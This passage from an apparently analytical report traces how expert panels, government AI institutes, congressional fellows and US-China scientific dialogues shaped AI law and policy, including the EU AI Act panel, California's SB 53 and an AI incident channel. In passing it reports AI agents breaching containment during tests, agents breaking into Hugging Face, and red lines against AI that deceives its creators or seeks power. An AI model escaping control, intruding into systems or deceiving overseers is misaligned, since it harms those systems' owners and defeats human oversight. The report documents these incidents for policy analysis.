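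On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the panel with Virkkunen to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. On the same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* dates a further set of questions to 6 November. Virkkunen said they covered how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

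The clearest evidence of what the panel did is in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. It says that since the special meeting the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. In those requests, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. Virkkunen described the questions of 6 November in much the same way, so those were probably the ones the panel had worked on.

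If so, the panel's advice reached a legally binding document within a month, which is faster uptake than any UN body has shown. It is less clear how much the experts changed. The AI Office had been asking developers about safety since August, and the demand that dpa-AFX reported on the day of the meeting is very unlikely to have resulted from that meeting. The Office would almost certainly have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic anyway. The panel may have improved the questions, for instance by having them cover all breaches, not only those the companies had chosen to disclose.

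The request for all breaches matters because the Commission knew little about them. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told Portuguese reporters that her officials had no overall picture and had learnt of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The panel has to point to a concrete, identifiable risk, which is hard when neither the regulator nor the developer has a full list of incidents.

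By 25 November there was no public sign of a qualified alert, and the Commission's account of that week's meeting mentions neither an alert nor a formal opinion. Virkkunen referred to the panel's recommendations in October, according to Arab48, but the Commission seems not to have published any. The panel may still have issued alerts, opinions or recommendations that weren't made public. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, and the regulation doesn't expressly require it to publish alerts. But the panel first met in person only on 23 November, and its members were still deciding what to work on.

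An alert might also have added little, because its purpose is to make the AI Office look at a risk, and the Office was already doing so. An alert would be more useful for a danger that officials had missed or did not want to pursue, but no such case is known.

The AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, 31 members could vote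 for an alert about an unreleased model, and the AI Office might have no power to act on it until the developer put the model on the market.

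## How do experts enter national governments and their laws?

The EU's Scientific Panel advises on a law that legislators have already passed. Elsewhere, experts sometimes get involved earlier, while politicians are still deciding whether to have a law. They may write a report commissioned by a government, take a job in a state institute, or work in a politician's office while an outside funder pays their salary. The best-documented case is in California, where the governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, asked experts for a report, and signed a different bill in 2025.

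### The veto and the commission

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the first bill, SB 1047. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut models down, assess the risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to supervise developers.

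Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons. The bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them, so it might miss a small but dangerous model while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of a large one. He also would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI capabilities are developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

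The same day, Governor Newsom announced that three scholars would help California design safeguards, according to his office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley.

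Newsom's choice of experts was not neutral, since Li had criticised SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, while Yoshua Bengio, whom he could also have asked, had supported it. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener protested that leading AI researchers had helped write his bill and that it was based on evidence. Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with his new initiative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom may have had other reasons for appointing a panel, but doing so let him reject a bill that much of Silicon Valley opposed without seeming to dismiss the danger.

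### What the panel recommended

The three leads assembled a team that brought the total to 23 authors, mostly from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, mainly from academics, companies and civil society groups. Bengio was among the reviewers. They published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), on 17 June.

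Newsom had asked for a trajectory analysis, but the panel mainly gave him a set of principles for making policy. The panel relied on the first *International AI Safety Report* to describe the state of the technology, and added some recent test results that developers had published about their own models. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

Its central idea was "trust but verify", which it drew partly from the history of other industries. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given governments better evidence in time to use it. They say they don't mean that AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco companies. (Some who commented on the draft still thought the comparison unfair, because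 AI developers already publish safety reports and frameworks.)

The argument depends only on an imbalance of information, and the panel cited figures as evidence of one. In a 2024 index of what major developers disclose, the average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the effects of models in use.

Most of the panel's recommendations would produce more information. Its members thought the evidence on several serious risks was growing but inconclusive, so they favoured rules that would generate more evidence: disclosure by developers, outside testing, incident reports, and protection for employees who raise concerns. Several of them made a similar case in *Science* that summer. This approach is easier to agree on than a ban or a licensing requirement, but it leaves open what a government should do if the new evidence confirms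 the risks.

The comments on the draft led to some changes. The final version has a stronger warning against relying only on training computation, and it puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of an incident and on the risks of models that developers use internally before release.

### The report beside the law

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Its first version included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the panel's final report. The duties to publish safety information and report incidents were added afterwards, while the bill was in the state Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

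The table compares the panel's main recommendations with the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| Subject | What the panel recommended | What the law requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish information on data, safety, security, testing before release, and effects in use | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model | Adopted for safety, security and testing; left out for data and effects in use |
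| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury; the public may also report | Adopted |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law, and consider covering contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only by employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Adopted for lawful dangers; weakened on who is covered |
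| Outside assessment | Independent testing, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors and how far these were involved | Testing weakened; legal protection left out |
| Thresholds | Do not use training computation alone; avoid general measures of company size; keep thresholds up to date | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties; a state department recommends updates every year | Mostly left out; updating weakened |

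Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, it must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or its risk assessments, however dangerous the model is, because its revenue is too low. If the start-up had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the law would not cover the model at all. The panel had warned about such cases and pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose influence was out of proportion to its size. But it had also said that a revenue test could make sense if the aim was to spare start-ups, which is one of the law's stated aims.

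A large developer could comply with the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it uses outside assessors very little. The omission of legal protection for researchers also matters, because some developers' terms of service let them ban people who probe their models for flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in an open letter in March 2024.

The whistleblower clause is similarly narrow. The new protection does not cover an engineer who maintains a company's servers if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, because assessing or managing such risks is not her job. California's older law still protects her if she reports a legal violation.

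### Did the panel change the law?

It is easy to show that SB 53 drew on the panel's work. The law names the panel in its opening findings and takes several other findings almost word for word from the panel's principles. One principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as instruments for transparency. The matching sentence in the law omits only third-party evaluations, so whoever adapted it had evidently read that recommendation and chosen to leave it out.

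Another finding in the statute lists AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks. The panel had used nearly the same words to summarise the *International AI Safety Report*, so the wording can be traced from an international assessment to the statute. Only the wording came from the report, though, since SB 1047 had covered cyberattacks and biological weapons before the first full Safety Report appeared.

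The same problem affects much of the law's substance. SB 1047 had already proposed published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Wiener put whistleblower protection into SB 53 before the panel published its draft. New York legislators also introduced a bill with safety protocols and incident reports in early March 2025, before the draft appeared, but they had followed the fight over SB 1047, so their bill is not an independent comparison. California would probably have considered these measures again without the panel.

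Two details are harder to explain that way. The law combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the panel recommended. The panel had also listed three practical questions to ask about any threshold: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider almost the same questions, in the same order, when it recommends new thresholds. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is hard to imagine a lobbyist asking for that list, so the panel almost certainly influenced this clause. But the clause is one of the weakest in the law, because legislators can ignore the department's recommendations.

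Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described an earlier version that let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. By the final vote, the bill provided only for yearly advice on the definition.

The panel's influence also doesn't explain why SB 53 left out four parts of the vetoed bill: compulsory audits, a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the Board of Frontier Models. The panel had not argued for removing any of these, and its case for independent verification, if anything, supports audits. The veto is a better explanation, because Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had rejected the earlier bill, and trade associations were still lobbying against the new one.

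But the veto and lobbying don't fully explain SB 53. The bill kept the 10²⁶ computation threshold from SB 1047, even though Newsom had objected to selecting models by size and the panel had advised against using computation alone. The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate its computation before training begins. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in September 2025, and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, asked for thresholds based on capabilities and uses, but none of them got what they wanted. The Senate had supported the bill unanimously before the publication duties were added, but it approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

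The veto and the opposition behind it are probably why California does not control the release of models, and the panel influenced some of the remaining rules on information.

The panel may have influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 more than the bill's wording. Secure AI Project told legislators that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53", while admitting that the report endorsed no specific bill. This is close to what Boswell calls substantiating use, since Wiener had wanted a law since 2024 and was now citing experts the governor had chosen, which would have made a second veto awkward for Newsom. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing with a supportive statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes. But the bill was also much milder than SB 1047, and Anthropic had endorsed it, so Newsom might have signed it without the report. To find out, a researcher would need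 his staff's notes on the bill from that summer, especially any that named the changes he required.

The law may also spread the panel's ideas beyond California. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed her state's bill that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

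### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government began hiring experts before it had decided on a law. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Hogarth later wrote that his department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited academics such as Yarin Gal from Oxford. In November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which later recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, among others. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave her access that no outside panel has.

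The institute's main advantage over such a panel is that it can test models itself, sometimes before release. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, lists tests of chemical, biological and cyber risks, of models' ability to manipulate people, and of safeguards against misuse. A minister can learn from the results what a new model can do, how easily a user can get round its safeguards, and how it compares with earlier models on the same tests. A developer can report the first two, but it has a commercial interest in the answers and usually can't run the same private tests on its rivals' unreleased models.

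Testing is less good at showing that a model is safe. Suppose testers ask a model 50 times to help with an attack and it refuses every time. If it helped in 6 per cent of such attempts on average, they would still see 50 refusals in about one of every 22 rounds of 50 requests (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The minister can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 6 per cent for requests like those. Even a much lower rate could matter for a model that receives millions of requests. A single completed attack is more informative, because it proves that the model can help with one under the test conditions.

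The institute depends on developers for this knowledge. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. In April 2024, POLITICO reported that several leading companies had not yet given it access to their models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. Rachovitsa thinks the institute has since succeeded in building partnerships with them. Its early assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, when other European agencies had little information about the model, supports her view. But the companies can end these partnerships, which gives the institute a reason not to offend them.

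### Why Britain had no frontier AI law

Before it won the election of July 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government's first legislative programme repeated the aim. In September 2026 there was still no bill. A lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the delay, because the institute had by then spent almost three years giving ministers evidence about such models.

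The timing suggests that American policy was one cause. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and days later it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and it was in a bitter dispute with musicians and publishers over the use of their work to train models, which made any AI bill harder to pass. All of these reasons could have contributed, and nobody outside government can say how much each did.

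In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, recommends proposals that also serve a government's other goals. Her advice helps explain why the institute did better than the bill. Institutes that monitor AI capabilities, one of her examples, help governments spot useful technology and defend against foreign threats as well as reduce the risks of AI. A binding law on developers is less attractive to a government that wants their investment.

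The institute may even have made a law seem less urgent. If ministers can already see some models before release, they gain less from a statute that compels developers to give access. I know of no document that proves this, but researchers should check it before counting the institute's existence as a success for legislation.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. In August 2024, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. A month later, Newsom cited the institute's work in his veto message as an example of policy informed by science.

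President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new mandate kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It added assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn. The institute's staff still give the government technical evidence, but on questions the new administration chose.

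Rachovitsa argues that the British and American institutes now deal only with security, meaning threats from malicious actors, and no longer study harm to people and society more widely. She reports that NIST told its outside partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The British institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in its public material. When the two governments proposed renaming the international network of such institutes, the other members refused, and the head of South Korea's institute said that safety risks "don't suddenly disappear".

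She has strong evidence that the language changed and that work on bias was lost, but the word "only" is too strong for Britain. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research programme on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and it still helps to run the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control. The American change was larger. CAISI's predecessor had helped to lead the international network, but the United States took no part in the network's second and third joint tests.

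Haas expected experts inside government to have a lasting effect, and in both countries they partly have, since testing survived a change of government. But neither institute's mandate rested on a law like SB 53, and ministers could rewrite it without asking a legislature. The mid-2026 executive order shows that officials in Washington still supported testing, though it let developers refuse.

### Fellows in Washington

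Some experts enter government as fellows, working in a politician's office or a government agency while an outside organisation pays their salary. American science societies have run such programmes for decades. The offices get technical help they could not otherwise afford, and fellows may brief a senator, draft hearing questions or comment on a bill.

In October 2023 POLITICO reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. POLITICO also reported that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

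Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that licensing advanced models might protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that it did not place fellows to promote a policy agenda, and that the fellows worked for their host offices.

Both sides could be right. A funder does not need to give instructions if it supports people who already share its concerns, and a senator who picks a fellow from a list may not notice who is missing from it. But the senator still chooses the fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice. Many AI researchers also worry about catastrophic risk independently of Moskovitz's funding. Disclosure is probably the more useful safeguard, because it would let a legislator who receives a memo on licensing know who paid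 its author.

Horizon was not unusual in taking money from people with an interest in AI. That December, POLITICO reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows placed in Senate offices by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more direct stake in the bills than Horizon's funders did.

POLITICO's reporting showed that fellows had access to Congress, but not that any clause or vote would have been different without them, and Congress had passed no licensing law by October 2026. Comparing offices with and without fellows would not show whether fellows made a difference, because a senator who asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already. If more offices ask for fellows than Horizon can supply, a researcher could compare the offices that got one with those that asked but didn't. With a few dozen offices and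 very few enacted AI laws, even that comparison might not detect an effect.

Interviews with scientists and engineers in policy jobs can show what they know, but not how they affect policy. *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* (Weichert, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in the US public and nonprofit sectors, all conducted before October 2023. The researchers recruited them through alumni of a National Academies policy fellowship and personal referrals. Each had a degree in science or engineering and did some work on AI policy. The interviewers asked them which AI ethics efforts they knew about.

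Six of the 15 people could not name or clearly describe any policy document. The other nine mentioned 21 between them, but one person accounted for ten. Five people mentioned the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and four each mentioned the EU AI Act and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Only one identified a specific bill in Congress, which concerned the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. Many thought the United States was behind other countries in regulating AI.

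This is some reason not to assume that a scientist in a policy job is an expert on AI policy. The evidence is limited, because the question tested what people recalled on the spot, and some may have worked on narrow technical subjects where the EU's law was irrelevant. The study also did not sample Horizon fellows, whose programme selects for an interest in emerging technology. Still, the result suggests that a technical degree and a policy job in Washington are not enough to give an office the knowledge it needs.

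### Which route can outsiders trace?

Expert influence on law is easiest to trace when it comes through commissioned reports. The California panel published its advice before legislators finished the bill, so anyone can compare the two texts and see that the bill omits a phrase about third-party evaluations. Other influence is harder to trace, because government institutes often share test results with ministers in private, and text drafted by a fellow appears under the senator's name.

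The California panel is easier to study than Britain's institute because the Stanford scholars' words appear in California legislation, while nothing from the institute appears in British legislation. But the panel was not necessarily more influential. British officials had tested the models, which the panel had not, and Leung could speak to the prime minister's staff while they were still deciding what to do.

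## Can expert networks carry ideas between the United States and China?

Experts who want the United States and China to agree on AI policy have to persuade two governments that distrust each other. Their main tool is unofficial dialogue, in which scientists and former officials from both countries meet without authority to negotiate. They try to draft a statement that both sides can accept, then take it home to the officials they know. Diplomats call these meetings "track two", or "track 1.5" when serving officials attend in a personal capacity.

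American and Chinese experts have to work to establish a common language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety may find that her Chinese colleague has prepared to discuss cybersecurity. If they clear up the misunderstanding over a weekend, their governments don't have to spend the first official session on it. Participants also learn which proposals the other government would reject at once. Officials can use that information even if they ignore the rest of the experts' statement. American and Soviet scientists held similar meetings before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though it is unclear how much they changed the views of Soviet officials.

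### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known meetings of this kind on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Most signatories of the meetings' statements are senior academics. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* reports that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner in Toronto, signed those from Beijing and Venice. Yoshua Bengio also takes part.

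The Beijing statement proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), recommended that states prepare jointly for emergencies involving such systems. An international body would bring their safety authorities together to work on incident reporting and contingency plans. Developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. Governments would also fund independent research on ways to verify safety claims, including those made by other countries. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how states might enforce these measures, for instance by letting only companies that meet global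 standards sell in their markets.

If the two governments granted these requests, a Chinese developer might have to satisfy foreign auditors, and an American developer would face a duty that Congress had not imposed by October 2026. The signatories spoke only for themselves, which left them free to make demands this large but also meant that neither government had to respond.

### The Singapore Consensus

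In April 2025 a larger group with a more modest aim met in Singapore, alongside a major machine-learning conference, to agree on priorities for safety research. The more than 100 participants came from 11 countries and included staff of American developers, researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from several governments' AI safety institutes.

The planning committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. It circulated a draft that built on the *International AI Safety Report*, then revised the draft over several rounds of comments. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records broad agreement rather than unanimity.

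The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems already in use. It argues that rivals can share some of this work without losing an advantage, just as competing aircraft makers share safety information. For example, a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users helps both countries and probably does little to make either one's models more capable. Other safety research is harder to separate from capabilities, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product or a weapon.

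The text covers technical research, not regulation. This made it easier for company employees and Chinese academics to support, and it means a government could welcome all of it without changing any policy.

### How experts reach decision-makers in China

Chinese scientists have several ways to tell their government what they heard abroad, though most of these leave little public record. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has traced how several Chinese AI rules came about. In his account, party leaders set the broad aims, while academics, think tanks and companies compete to supply the details.

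The 2023 rules on generative AI are a good example because both the draft and the final text are public. In April, the internet regulator proposed requiring all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Chinese academics and companies criticised the draft. The July version called for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models not offered to the public. The critics probably influenced the change, but it is hard to separate the academics' influence from the companies', or from the government's own wish to help a young industry in a weak economy.

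Academics have had less success with a general AI law. Two teams published drafts, in 2023 and 2024, but the State Council dropped the planned law from its legislative programme in 2025.

Much of the detail of Chinese AI policy is in technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, draws on companies, universities and state institutes. Under its 2024 requirements for generative AI, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what their models produce. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, wrote in 2025 that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which includes its own red lines.

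A few experts speak directly to China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI. At the same session, President Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, although he may not have got the idea from the lecture.

In February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Researchers at Carnegie concluded that year that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that, unlike the British institute, it did not test models. Xue and Yao are both associated with it.

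The same few people turn up repeatedly. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) has 30 authors, including Bengio and Sheehan on one side and Xue, Tse and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the other. This makes it easy for ideas to pass between the two countries, but the exchange would suffer badly if a handful of people lost their posts or their permission to travel.

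The Beijing dialogue may have influenced the safety framework that TC260 published six months later, in September 2024. The framework warns of AI systems copying themselves and seeking power, two of the dialogue's red lines. But researchers had written about both dangers in English for years. The framework also mentions machines becoming self-aware, which the red lines do not, so its drafters had other sources. Evidence that a drafter attended the dialogue would strengthen the case for its influence.

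### From Geneva to the incident channel

The two governments have also discussed AI directly. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI since 2019 and may have helped bring about the agreement. But the American government had already committed itself to human control in 2022, so the experts would have to have influenced Beijing's decision to agree, and there is little public evidence of what prompted that decision.

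The arrangement that Xi and President Trump announced in September 2026 is easier to follow, because it took shape in steps:

1. **May.** Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.
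2. **September.** Officials held a first session during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.
3. **Late September.** After a summit in Washington, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks in November, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

The United States and China did not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China said only that it respected the American wording.

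The Venice statement had called for incident reporting two years earlier, so the scientists can claim at least some credit for the idea. Their other proposals were less successful.

| What the Venice statement asked for | What the two governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and contingency plans | A channel for AI incidents, with no published threshold for using it |
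| Developers show their own authorities that systems will not cross red lines | Nothing |
| Independent research on verification | A plan to share testing methods |
| An international body for safety authorities | Nothing; the governments talk directly |

The last row reflects a real disagreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States sent a White House adviser to the UN's Geneva Dialogue in July, and she spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

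There is no public sign that anyone took the Venice proposals to Bessent or He. In his own explanations, Bessent cites new dangers. In May he spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors, a month after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview for fear of cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, and by late September he was also citing AI agents that nobody can control.

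Trump and Xi decided to hold a dialogue two months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have caused that decision. It could well have caused the incident channel, which came afterwards. In Haas's account, officials look for an interpretation after a crisis, and the scientists may still have supplied it. But a hotline is also the obvious thing to propose when two rivals fear an accident, and Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963.

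Other contacts came too late to have influenced the decision to open the channel. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi discussed AI with John Thornton of the Asia Society and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who had been calling for cooperation with China on AI since 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The meeting shows high-level access, but the governments had announced the channel a month earlier.

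At least one piece of expert advice seems to have had little effect. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy suggested to AFP that holding separate meetings on advanced chip exports might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. The governments instead assigned AI to their trade negotiators, though the negotiators may have kept the two subjects separate in their meetings.

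### What the channel still needs

If an American company's AI agent broke into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and shut it down, Washington could warn Beijing only if the company had told Washington. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, therefore thinks that each government first needs to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. He also expects the channel to need technical staff. The Venice statement asked for something close to the company reporting requirement, so the governments may need more of the scientists' plan than they have adopted.

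The United States and China must also decide how senior an official should receive each warning. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A break-in at a hospital probably doesn't need to reach Xi or Trump, but someone still has to respond to the warning.

Bessent said on 10 November that the next round of talks would cover testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had set it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but by 4 December there was no public sign that it had taken place. Chinese state media had reported the September session promptly, for example in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so a week of silence is some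 reason to suspect a delay, though the two sides may have met without announcing it.

### Do governments allow these meetings because they cost nothing?

Sceptics think these exchanges achieve little. A government that lets its scientists sign a statement on AI safety looks responsible without giving anything up. Chinese participants work for universities and laboratories that the party-state controls, so they cannot depart far from official positions. Americans who think they are persuading an independent colleague may only be hearing government policy.

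The leaders' own agreements give this view some support. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included that agreement. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, and nobody explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already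 be close to the most the relationship allows.

Hinton argues that governments will not cooperate on cyberattacks or weapons, where their interests conflict, but that none of them wants AI to take control from people, so each would gain if another learnt how to prevent it. He compares this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. The argument is sound, but it depends on leaders believing that loss of control is a serious danger, and in Shenzhen Trump called the technology "almost completely good".

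Chinese participants also don't always repeat official positions. Yao signed a statement supporting compulsory safety demonstrations and market access tied to global standards, neither of which was Chinese policy on frontier AI. He could hardly have done so repeatedly if the authorities had strongly objected, so his signature gave Americans a hint of what Beijing might tolerate. An American scientist's signature is much weaker evidence of Washington's views, because American scientists don't need permission to sign.

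A fair test of whether expert networks carry ideas between the two countries would use a proposal that requires both governments to give something up. Abiri (2026) published one, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, three days before the countries' AI talks were due. He wanted their next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had promised only shared testing methods and an alert channel, so if release requirements appear on a later agenda, it will be worth asking who put them there.

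## Who are the AI experts, and do they agree?

The scientists who signed the Beijing and Venice statements agreed that AI systems might one day escape human control. Many of their colleagues doubt it, and others think governments should first deal with the harm AI already does. Ministers seeking expert advice therefore have to choose which experts to ask.

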